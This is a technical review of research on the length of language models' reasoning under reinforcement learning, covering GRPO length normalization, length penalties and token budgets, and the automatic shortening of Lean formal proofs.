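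*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives a model part of another model's reasoning and asks it to predict the final answer, rather than asking a judge for an opinion. The model doesn't see the original problem, so it can't solve it independently. A variant has each model continue its own reasoning, which can show whether a style has become a private code.

Roytburg and colleagues had small models continue the reasoning of 12 larger ones, to measure how useful that reasoning was to a weaker model. The most accurate of the 12 were not consistently more or less useful. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked near the bottom for usefulness. GPT-OSS-20B came second in accuracy and tied for eighth in usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking and an updated version of R1 tied for third in accuracy, and ranked first and third in usefulness. Across all 12, usefulness fell slightly as accuracy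 rose, with a correlation of −0.35, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. A summary can be clear even when the full reasoning is not. Comparisons that include these models, such as the 14-model study that favoured Claude, therefore depend on whether the researchers had the full reasoning.

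## Overlong reasoning and length penalties

Users of reasoning models pay for every token and wait while the model writes it, so unnecessary reasoning wastes money and time even if nobody reads it. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate R1's text, "How much is 1+1?" It wrote more than a page before answering. A version they had trained to prefer short correct answers needed only a few tokens.

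### How much reasoning a model can do without

Most problems need some reasoning, so the useful measurement is how much a model can cut before it gets more answers wrong. Arora and Zanette's training took only 100 steps and changed the same model's results as follows:

| Test | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | about 50% fewer | about the same |
| MATH (competition problems) | 30% fewer | 1% lower |
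| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 16% fewer | slightly higher |

The model could drop half its reasoning on the easiest problems but much less on the hardest. These figures may understate how much the dropped reasoning helped, because reinforcement learning can also raise accuracy and hide part of the loss. In the same experiments, heavier length penalties saved more tokens but gave lower accuracy.

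Training a model to reason briefly works much better than cutting its reasoning off partway. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to fit its reasoning into a given number of tokens and compared it with S1, a method that stops the reasoning when the budget runs out. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained model's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher. This suggests that the excess is spread throughout the reasoning, not only after the answer.

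Long answers are also more often wrong. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found that on MATH, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used an average of 3,204 tokens when it was right and 10,436 when it was wrong. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the averages were 529 and 1,107. They take this as evidence that concise reasoning correlates with accurate reasoning. But the averages combine easy and hard problems, and a hard problem makes an answer both longer and more likely to be wrong. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would be a better test.

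### Dividing by the length of the answer

Part of the growth in length comes from a detail of the training algorithm. GRPO gives each answer a score *A*, which is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones when a group contains both. The usual version then divides the answer's contribution to training by its number of tokens, including the reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, worked out what this division does. If *A* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the push on each token is:

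| Answer | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty. Dividing by length therefore favours long answers when the model is wrong and short ones when it is right. This bias can lengthen a model's answers overall only if the effect on wrong answers is stronger, which is most likely when the model fails often.

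Software for PPO often includes this division, although PPO's formula doesn't. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source versions of PPO for language models, and all five divided by the length of the answer. They suspect that programmers carried the step over from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. In pretraining, every sequence has the same length, so dividing by it treats all sequences alike.

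Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a fixed constant instead. It also stops dividing *A* by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with both algorithms on questions from MATH. At first, answers grew longer under both as the model earned more reward. After the reward began to level off, answers kept growing only under ordinary GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, with no loss of accuracy.

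So the division explains some of the growth late in training but not the growth that accompanied the early gains. Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that answers grow longer mainly because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, whether or not it helped, and because of the division by length. On this view, length penalties treat only a symptom. Equal credit lets padding survive, but it doesn't by itself favour long answers over short ones, so the pressure towards length has to come from the division or from some real advantage of long answers.

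### Wrong answers and the choice to stop

Fatemi and colleagues think Liu and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. Dividing by length gives each token in a longer answer a smaller share, but the longer answer also has more tokens to add up. For example, 1,000 tokens at −0.001 each total −1, and so do 100 tokens at −0.01 each.

An alternative explanation for changes in answer length involves the special token that a model writes to end its answer. When an answer is wrong, training lowers the probability of all its tokens, including that one, so the model becomes less likely to stop at the same point. When an answer is right, stopping there becomes more likely. On this account, a model that trains mostly on problems it can't solve will write longer and longer answers, while one that trains on problems it can solve will write shorter ones.

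The argument covers only the last token. At every earlier token in a wrong answer, the model continued instead of stopping, and training makes those continuations less likely too. Whether the answer gets longer or shorter depends on how all these changes combine, which the theorem about the final token doesn't establish.

For PPO, Fatemi and colleagues have a stronger argument. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward. Suppose the actual reward differs from the prediction by *R*. With a common setting, called *λ*, of 0.95, the last token gets credit of *R*, the token before it 0.95*R*, the one before that 0.95² × *R*, and so on. If the predictions are otherwise steady, these add up to about 20*R* for any long answer. The software then divides by the number of tokens *T*, which gives an average credit per token of about

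*R* / (*T*(1 − *λ*))

If *R* is −0.5, this comes to −0.1 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.01 for one of 1,000. Longer wrong answers are again penalized less, while shorter right answers are favored. The *T* in this formula comes from the same division that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO software and regard as a mistake. The two groups disagree about GRPO but describe the same mechanism for PPO.

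Fatemi and colleagues tested their explanation on four Olympiad problems that their model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model related to the one above, never solved. Every answer received the same reward of −0.5, so the reward did not favor any answer over another, but the answers still grew longer under PPO.

GRPO had the opposite effect on unsolvable problems, making answers very short instead of very long. When every answer in a group is wrong, every *A* is zero, so only the KL penalty drives training. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because a short answer has less room to differ from what the original model would have written.

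### Do harder problems need longer answers?

DeepSeek interpreted R1-Zero's longer reasoning as a sign that the model was learning to think harder, and some evidence supports this. Aggarwal and Welleck found that each doubling of the token budget raised accuracy in mathematics by a similar amount. Words associated with checking and self-correction were also about twice as frequent per token with a budget of 4,096 tokens as with 512. Under Dr. GRPO, some growth in length remained while the reward was still rising, which also fits the idea that the model was using the extra steps.

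However, words like "wait" are weak evidence of useful checking. Liu and colleagues found them in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, before any reinforcement learning. They also found that R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained such self-reflection.

Reinforcement learning can also make answers shorter without a length penalty. Arora and Zanette saw this on MATH and AIME with the weight of their length penalty set to zero. They suggest this happened because the models had copied long reasoning from R1 without any reinforcement learning of their own, or because the training problems were too easy. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on three small sets of AIME problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Accuracy rose and answers became shorter in every case, with both PPO and GRPO.

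These results are easier to reconcile if training has no fixed effect on length. R1-Zero started from a model that had never learned to reason at length, so it had useful steps to add. The small models started with R1's long-winded style, so they had plenty to remove. A model's success rate also matters, since both the division by length and the stopping argument favour long answers only when the answers are wrong.

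### Comparing answers to the same question

A developer who wants shorter reasoning has to decide what counts as too long. A thousand tokens is a lot for an addition problem and very little for an Olympiad problem. One solution is to compare the length of each answer with the lengths of other answers the model wrote for the same question.

Arora and Zanette's reward does this only for right answers:

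reward = 1 − *α* × σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation), if the answer is right

reward = 0, if it is wrong

The mean and standard deviation cover only the right answers to that question. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *α* sets the weight of the penalty. If *α* is 0.2, a right answer of average length gets 0.90, one a standard deviation longer gets 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.95. A right answer of any length gets at least 0.80, so it always scores higher than a wrong one.

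This reward is correctness-gated, meaning that a shorter response earns a higher reward only if its answer is right. Arora and Zanette prove that the best possible model under this reward still answers every question correctly, provided that it can produce a right answer to every question and can learn any distribution of answers. Real models don't fully meet either condition, and the proof doesn't cover what happens during training before a model reaches that optimum.

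Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe a different formula, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train its Kimi k1.5 model. It places each answer between the shortest and the longest in its group:

length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A right answer gets this amount. A wrong answer gets the same amount if it is negative and zero otherwise, so a model can't earn anything by being quickly wrong. Training then multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. For a group whose lengths run from 200 to 1,000 tokens, the length rewards are:

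| Length | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | +0.5 | 0 |
| 400 tokens | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The shortest and longest answers in a group strongly influence the scores. If the longest answer ran to 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the 400-token answer would get 0.48, almost as much as the 200-token one. If the group contained only answers of 200 and 201 tokens, they would get +0.5 and −0.5, even though the difference in length is negligible.

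Moonshot found that the penalty could slow training early on, so it trained the model without the penalty at first and added it later. This order makes sense because a model that hasn't yet learned to solve a problem has few right answers to choose between, and it may need long attempts to find any.

### Token budgets and length limits

Aggarwal and Welleck's method lets the user choose the length. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training question, with a target picked at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

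(1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) − *α* × |target − length|

with *α* at 0.0003. A right answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens gets 0.7, whether it is too long or too short. The resulting model, L1-Exact, therefore learns to fill the space when the target is more than it needs, which is useful for controlling length but does nothing to remove padding. This reward isn't correctness-gated either. A right answer that misses by 3,900 tokens gets −0.17, less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length.

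They then trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the target as an upper limit. A right answer gets

*α* × (target − length) + 0.5

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. A wrong answer gets 0. If *α* is again 0.0003, a right answer gets 0.5 at the target length, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. From about 1,670 tokens over the limit, a right answer is worth no more than a wrong one.

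L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than a model trained from the same starting point without length targets. Most of the difference was on AIME, where the unrestricted model could write very long chains of reasoning. L1-Max matched the unrestricted model, often with half as many tokens as L1-Exact. On four sets of mathematics problems, L1-Max averaged 47.8% using about 816 tokens per answer, while GPT-4o averaged 45.6% using 840. GPT-4o is far larger, but OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length.

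L1-Exact controlled length less reliably outside mathematics. Its average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems, but off by about 21% on science and law-school reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge. More training halved the error on the reasoning questions.

Other developers don't penalize length until an answer approaches the limit. Training runs need some maximum length, and developers usually give a low reward to any answer that reaches it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, points out that this can punish sound reasoning just for being too long. It first addressed this by ignoring such answers during training, and then by adding a penalty that starts at a set length and grows steadily over an interval before the cut-off. This penalty mainly prevents extremely long answers. An answer that takes 5,000 tokens when 500 would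 do is not penalized if the penalty starts above that length.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, to encourage a model that can't solve a problem to keep trying. In one set of experiments, the reward for a right answer fell along a cosine curve from 2 for a very short answer to 1 at the limit of about 14,000 tokens. The reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0 over the same range, and an answer that exceeded the limit got −10.

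Moonshot's formula has the opposite incentive, since it penalises long wrong answers but not short wrong ones. Both choices are defensible, because extra attempts are worthwhile on a problem that the model might still solve and wasteful on one that it can't. A reward based on the final answer doesn't indicate which case applies.

### What shorter reasoning costs on hard problems

Arora and Zanette's method adapts to difficulty to some extent, because it compares each answer only with others to the same question. With *α* at 0.2, the trained model used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME than a model trained the same way without a penalty. Reasoning on AIME fell from about 14,000 tokens in the original model to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%.

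Fatemi and colleagues got similar savings with no length penalty at all. Following their theory that solvable problems encourage brevity, they gave two models a second round of PPO on just eight problems from MATH. These are the results before and after:

| Test | 1.5B tokens | 1.5B accuracy | 7B tokens | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
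| AMC 2023 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 5,674 → 3,220 | 89.4% → 88.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| Science and engineering | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6% → 53.1% | 1,093 → 701 | 50.7% → 58.1% |

The paper concludes that the models became more concise without losing accuracy, and the average over the four tests rose slightly for both models. But that rise comes entirely from the multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points in all six mathematics comparisons. The science gains may also have little to do with better reasoning, because the reward included a penalty for failing to put the final answer in a box, and a model that learns to present its answers properly will score higher. Many users would still accept a loss of two points in accuracy to halve the number of tokens.

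Some shortening of a model's reasoning can improve accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models under matched conditions, varying the type and weight of the length penalty. In many of their comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. They saw the same pattern when they trained one of the models to write code. But for Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalty or slightly better.

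One of the penalties they tested, ALP, depends on how difficult the question is:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − *β* × length × max(share of answers that are right, 1/*G*)

Here *G* is the number of answers in the group. If *β* is 0.0001, an answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.1 on a question that the model always solves and 0.0125 on one that it solves one time in eight. So the model can write eight times as much on the harder question for the same penalty.

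Nohara and colleagues also examined why the longest answers were less accurate. They sampled many answers to each problem and found that with longer reasoning, the most common answer was right on more problems, even where overall accuracy had stopped improving. But individual answers also differed from the most common one more often. Suppose a model with short reasoning has a correct most common answer on 60 of 100 problems and gives that answer 90% of the time. A model with longer reasoning has one on 70 problems but gives it only 75% of the time. If all their other answers are wrong, the first model scores 54% on a single attempt and the second 52.5%.

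The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Moderate reasoning is better for someone who asks once, while longer reasoning is better for someone who can ask many times and take the majority answer, even though each attempt uses more compute and is less reliable. The 16,000-token training limit may have contributed to the decline, since a model that averages more than 12,000 tokens probably hit the limit quite often during training.

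Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, worry that a length reward makes a model concentrate on easy questions, where short right answers are easiest to find. They give each right answer a reward of *e*^(−*αz*), where *z* is its length measured in standard deviations from the mean, and then multiply its advantage *A* by a weight that depends on the question's difficulty. A right answer gets a weight of 1.50 if it is the only right one of eight, and 0.64 if seven of the eight are right.

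They also noticed a subtler problem: as training went on, the model solved more problems on a typical attempt, but there were fewer problems that it solved on every attempt. They blame the length limit together with the reward of 0 for wrong answers, which makes a hasty guess better than an unfinished argument. The length reward made this happen sooner. Their remedy is to give wrong answers a reward of −1, so that guessing is worthwhile only if the guess is more likely than not to be right. They report that this improved both accuracy and consistency.

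### How length penalties fail

The most dramatic failures come from combining a length penalty with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose every answer to a question is right, and Arora and Zanette's rewards are spread evenly between 1 − *α* and 1. The mean is 1 − *α*/2 and the standard deviation is *α*/√12. The shortest answer then gets

*A* = (*α*/2) / (*α*/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The *α* cancels out, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. GRPO also assigns an *A* of 1.73 to a right answer when only 4 of 16 are right, so training reinforces the shortest answer as strongly as a correct answer to a problem the model usually gets wrong. When Arora and Zanette tried this version, answers shortened very quickly and accuracy dropped sharply. They left out the division for their main results. The same arithmetic explains why a single foreign word can incur a heavy penalty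 under a language-consistency reward.

Length rewards cause a different problem when every answer in a group is wrong. *EFRame* (2025) points out that if the length reward applies to wrong answers too, it becomes the only difference between their rewards, so training encourages the shortest wrong answer. The paper therefore uses plain right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible. Correctness-gating also solves this problem, because every wrong answer then gets the same reward, but it doesn't help when every answer is right.

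In that case, even the gated reward can make correct answers less likely. If all the answers to a question are right, the longer ones score below the group's average, so training discourages them. DRPO, another method in Nohara and colleagues' comparison, avoids this by giving more weight to shorter right answers while still reinforcing every right answer. Accuracy still peaked at a moderate length and then levelled off or fell, as it did with the other penalties.

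A length penalty can also shorten answers too fast. Arora and Zanette's models lost noticeably more accuracy with *α* at 0.4, the heaviest penalty tested, than with lighter penalties. Their answers shortened so quickly that the models probably left out steps instead of learning to reason more efficiently.

Even when accuracy doesn't drop, shortening the reasoning may remove parts that a reader would want for verifying the result. At small budgets, L1 often gives only the final answer after its reasoning. Words that mark a conclusion were two to ten times as common at larger budgets, and checking was also more common. The studies in this area measure tokens and accuracy, not whether shorter reasoning is easier or harder to follow. In Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of 12 models, those with the shortest reasoning were not the most useful to a weaker reader, which gives some reason for concern.

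Developers must also tune the penalty's weight, as with parsimony pressure in genetic programming. Nohara and colleagues found that the best weight varied with both the method and the model, so a value that works for one model may be too strong or too weak for another. They also tried a fourth method, GFPO, which trains on only some of the sampled answers, chosen by length. They could not reproduce its reported reduction in length, which suggests that some published methods may not transfer at all.

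Developers can use constrained training to avoid choosing a penalty weight by hand. They set a limit on average answer length, and the algorithm typically raises the penalty when the average exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. *LACONIC* (2026) applies constrained reinforcement learning to the length of language models' answers. A limit is easier to choose than a weight because it is in tokens, which developers can relate to cost, but they still have to know how many tokens the problems need.

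Other recent work changes which answers the model learns from, or how much each one counts. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) truncates outliers, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales the rewards within each group, and *QLPO* (2026) uses weighted sampling. Single-attempt accuracy alone can't show whether methods like these avoid a trade-off, because in Nohara and colleagues' experiments a penalty could improve it while making the model's most common answer wrong on more problems.

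## Long formal proofs and a model trained to shorten them

Seed-Prover's Lean proof of problem 1 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has 4,357 lines and, by Gu and colleagues' count, 16 times as many characters as the informal version. Some of the extra length comes from using Lean, which requires a justification for steps that a mathematician would skip. But their system, ProofOptimizer, shortened the proof by 44% and Lean still accepted it, so a large part of the original was unnecessary.

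A long proof is a different problem from long reasoning because the proof is what the user asked for. Mathematicians may want to read it, reuse parts of it or add it to a library. Lean can check any rewritten version, so developers can shorten the proof after it is generated instead of changing the prover. This is called post-hoc simplification.

### A proof that tries 448 numbers

One of the proofs that Gu and colleagues print is about a negative whole number *x*. Dividing 24*x* by 1,199 leaves a remainder of 15, and the task is to prove that *x* is at most −449. The problem comes from miniF2F, a standard test set of mostly competition problems. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof goes roughly like this in ordinary language:

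```
 1  We want x ≤ -449.
 2  Suppose instead that x > -449.
 3  Then -448 ≤ x.
 4  Recall that x < 0.
 5  Recall that 24x leaves remainder 15.
 6  Also, x ≥ -448.
 7  Also, x ≤ -1.
 8  We want a contradiction.
 9  Note that x ≥ -448.
10  Note that x ≤ -1.
11  Try x = -448, -447, ..., -1. None of them works.
12  That is the contradiction.
13  So x ≤ -449.
```

Lines 4 and 5 repeat what the problem already gave. Lines 3, 6 and 9 are the same fact, and so are lines 7 and 10. Line 11 splits the problem into 448 cases and runs further solvers on them.

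ProofOptimizer replaced all of this with one command, `omega`, which solves problems in whole-number arithmetic, including ones about remainders. Checking time fell from 2.5 seconds to 0.5. Goedel-Prover-V2 never found this proof in 64 attempts. A proof this rare would seldom be reinforced in training. But the prover made those attempts after training, so they don't show whether the short proof was always rare or became rare during training.

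Neither version shows where −449 comes from, which a person would want to know. Since 24 × 50 is 1,200, one more than 1,199, multiplying the remainder by 50 shows that *x* leaves a remainder of 750. The largest negative number with that remainder is 750 − 1,199, which is −449.

A single command can also contain unneeded material. For an inequality from the 1983 Olympiad, Goedel-Prover-V2 called `nlinarith`, the solver that tries multiplying facts together, and gave it 18 facts as hints. Six were enough, and using only those cut the time to check the proof from 5.6 seconds to 1.2.

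### Learning to shorten without examples

Hardly any collections of long proofs paired with shorter versions existed, so Gu and colleagues made their own training data. They began with problems that had solutions in ordinary language and trained a model to turn each solution into a Lean outline, usually of two to ten steps, with the details left blank. Each blank became a small theorem, for a total of 518,000. They discarded those that Lean's automatic solvers could prove and gave the remaining 307,000 to Goedel-Prover-V2. It proved 145,000, and these were the proofs to be shortened.

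The shortener is a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, that was first trained on general Lean tasks. It was then trained by expert iteration, which alternates between generating examples and learning from them. The model tried to write four shorter versions of each proof, and a check in Lean removed the invalid ones. If the best remaining version was at least 20% shorter than the original, the pair became a training example. The next round started from the shortened proofs. Its examples also paired the original long proofs with the newest short ones, so that the model could learn to make large cuts in one step.

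They also trained a version with reinforcement learning, after two rounds of expert iteration. If *x* is the original proof, *y* is the new one and |*x*| means the length of *x* in tokens, the reward is

(|*x*| − |*y*|) / |*x*|

when Lean accepts *y* and *y* is no longer than *x*, and 0 otherwise. (The paper prints the top line as |*y*| − |*x*|, which would punish the model for succeeding. This is evidently a slip, since the text describes the reward as relative shortening.) For a proof of 200 tokens, a valid version of 50 tokens earns 0.75 and a valid version of 150 earns 0.25. A two-token proof that Lean rejects earns nothing.

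Like some length penalties on reasoning, this reward favors brevity only when the output is correct. A failed attempt does less harm here because the original proof is still available, whereas a model that reasons too briefly may get the answer wrong. Gu and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small differences in length didn't produce large training signals.

The table gives the average percentage by which each method shortened a proof, from one attempt and from the best of 32 attempts. PutnamBench is a set of problems from a university-level competition.

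| Method | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no special training | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

Reinforcement learning did better on single attempts, but its attempts were less varied, so it gained less from making 32 of them. Nguyen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained models to solve mathematics problems. In the last row, the model practises on the same proofs that it has to shorten. This isn't cheating, because shortening needs no answer key, and Lean checks which attempts are valid.

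### Shortening the same proof again and again

The best results came from repetition. Gu and colleagues had the model write many shorter versions of a proof, kept the shortest valid one and used that as the starting point for the next round. This depends on variety, so they used the model from expert iteration. It made 64 attempts per proof in each of the first six rounds and 1,024 in each of the last two. The average lengths in tokens were:

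| Test set | Original | After linter | Round 1 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (194 proofs) | 334 | 302 | 144 | 104 | 75 |
| PutnamBench (75 proofs) | 1,468 | 1,359 | 1,123 | 969 | 811 |

The linter, which deletes commands that leave the proof state unchanged, removed less than a tenth of the length, so such commands account for little of the bloat. It would miss lines 4 and 5 of the earlier example, because restating a known fact changes the state by adding a second copy.

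The average proof became 87.9% shorter on miniF2F and 57.2% shorter on PutnamBench. The total number of tokens fell by less, about 78% and 45%, because long proofs, which most need shortening, were harder to shorten.

For the four Olympiad proofs that ByteDance released, Gu and colleagues had to shorten each lemma separately, because the whole proofs were too long for the model:

| Problem | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction | Seconds to check before | Seconds to check after |
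|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% | 399.7 | 392.3 |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% | 39.7 | 39.1 |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% | 453.8 | 362.5 |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% | 61.0 | 33.7 |

The system shortened proofs one lemma at a time and kept the statement of every lemma, so it could not detect when a proof had too many lemmas or took a roundabout approach. The proof of Problem 1 still had 80 theorems at the end. Each problem also took about 3,000 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip.

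Gu and colleagues also tried to repair failed attempts. They gave the invalid proofs to Goedel-Prover-V2 along with Lean's error messages, and it repaired 62% of them on miniF2F and 17% on PutnamBench. Most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals. Even after the linter trimmed them, only 4.8% on miniF2F and 1.8% on PutnamBench were shorter than the best version ProofOptimizer had already found. Goedel-Prover-V2 had learned to make proofs pass, so it unsurprisingly put back much of what the shortener had taken out. Making 64 more attempts instead worked slightly better.

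### Short proofs that are slow to check

A reward for short proofs ignores how long Lean takes to check them. Another miniF2F problem gives two positive whole numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112, and asks for a proof that their sum is at least 72. Goedel-Prover-V2 assumed that the sum was less than 72, so that each number was at most 71, and tried every value of the first number. It called `omega` on each value before trying any values of the second number, and this ruled out 69 of the 71. Lean then had to try the second number's values for only the two that remained, or about 142 pairs.

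ProofOptimizer removed the call to `omega` because the proof was valid without it. Lean then had to try all 5,041 pairs, which raised the checking time from 4.9 seconds to 74.6.

Gu and colleagues report that most proofs got faster, with 114 of the 194 miniF2F proofs and 50 of the 75 from PutnamBench speeding up by more than 10%. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) timed the shortened miniF2F proofs and found that they saved about a second each on average, but that the average percentage change was a 12.9% slowdown. These figures can both be true because some proofs slowed down by a large percentage but only a few seconds. One went from 0.9 seconds to 10.8, which adds only about ten seconds but counts as an increase of more than 1,000%.

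To fix this, Gu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds on miniF2F but kept the version of each proof with the fewest heartbeats, Lean's own count of the work it does, instead of the shortest version. The short but slow proofs disappeared, and 81 proofs became more than 50% faster, compared with 56 before. The proofs were somewhat longer, averaging 96 tokens instead of 75, but this is probably the better trade-off for most users.

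### ImProver and later systems

ImProver, an earlier system that Riyaz Ahuja and colleagues described in 2024, needed no special training. According to *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026), ImProver uses Lean's feedback, searches for relevant material and shows the model the intermediate states of the proof, and users can choose what to optimise. Gu and colleagues say that such methods can shorten proofs written by people but are ineffective on the very long ones that trained provers write. To support this, they tested general models rather than ImProver itself, and found that giving the models a similar view of the proof states made little difference.

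Lu and colleagues went back to general models and got shorter proofs than ProofOptimizer did. Their system has a bank of 9,237 shortening strategies, each with instructions for when and how to use it. A general model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, receives the strategies that seem relevant, plans the changes, makes them and fixes any errors. Starting from the same long proofs as ProofOptimizer, the system shortened the average proof by 88.4% on miniF2F and 70.4% on PutnamBench. Without the strategy bank, the reduction on PutnamBench was 62.0%, still more than ProofOptimizer's 57.2%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using a newer general model with a planning step, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether special training is worthwhile.

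Using this system to optimize only for brevity caused the same problem with checking time, but more severely. Its miniF2F proofs took about twice as long to check on average in relative terms. The researchers had recorded how each strategy usually affected checking time. When the system prioritized the strategies that saved time, the proofs became 30% faster to check on average.

Lean and its libraries change often, and old proofs can stop working. Of the 194 original miniF2F proofs, 140 still worked in a much later version of Lean, compared with 161 of ProofOptimizer's shortened versions and 166 of Lu and colleagues', presumably because a shorter proof contains fewer things that can break. On PutnamBench, however, the originals kept working more often than either set of shortened proofs, so shorter proofs don't reliably last longer.

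*Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* treats proof length, the computation needed to check a proof, and compatibility with different versions of Lean as separate aims. Its system keeps the best verified proof found so far while a model proposes replacements. The system then tries a fixed set of automatic clean-ups.

### How proofs written by people compare

If proofs written by people were just as easy to shorten, there would be less reason to blame the provers' training. Lu and colleagues shortened proofs written by people in four research projects by 20% to 34% on average, far less than the 70% to 88% on competition problems. But research proofs rely more on other lemmas and are harder to rewrite, which may explain some of the gap.

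In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and compared them with mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people have written and reviewed. Because mathlib is unusually polished, he also included two human research projects. He measured the complete logical object that Lean's kernel checks, not the text the author typed.

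His most useful measure concerns intermediate claims. A proof can establish a claim once, give it a name and refer back to it. If the claim's own proof has *p* steps and the author uses it *u* times, naming it makes the whole proof smaller only when

(*u* − 1) × *p* > *u* + 1

Stating a claim separately shortens a proof only if the author uses the claim more than once. If the claim takes ten steps to prove, using it twice saves repeating those ten steps and adds only three.

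| | mathlib | Research by people | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that would be smaller without their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Steps in a typical theorem | 18.5 | 29.0 | 27.0 |

OpenAI's proofs were longer than mathlib's mainly because they called automatic solvers more often, and a solver writes a long justification into the finished proof. They were not longer than the proofs from the two research efforts, but they contained more claims that saved no space than either those proofs or mathlib's. They also repeated pieces of argument that could have been named once and reused to save space. Among proofs that called no solvers, mathlib's achieved 86% of the available saving, the research efforts' 82% and OpenAI's 55%.

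So these AI-written proofs are distinctive for something other than sheer length. The comparison can't show that the reward is responsible, since Aryal didn't have models trained with different rewards. The surplus claims aren't necessarily bad for a reader. In mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims are used only once. Such claims make the proof larger, but they break it into parts that a person can take in one at a time.

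### Is a shorter proof easier to understand?

Gu and colleagues measure a proof's simplicity by its length. They hope shorter proofs will be easier to understand, but they didn't test this on people.

Some of their examples do look clearer. One problem defines a sequence by a complicated rule and asks for a proof that its *n*th term is *n*! + 2ⁿ. The original proof stated this formula three times, one inside another, before starting the induction. The shortened version has 34 tokens instead of 320, and anyone who knows some Lean can see that it checks the first three terms and then shows that each later term follows from earlier ones.

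But many miniF2F proofs shrank to a single call to an automatic solver, and a reader learns even less from these than from the three-line proof that *abc* = −56. ProofOptimizer's measure also ignores comments, which can be the most helpful part of a proof.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proof-Refactor* that length is the wrong target. Their system looks for parts of a long proof that would make useful lemmas, restates them in a more general form, proves them and rebuilds the original proof around them. It has no step for shortening the proof.

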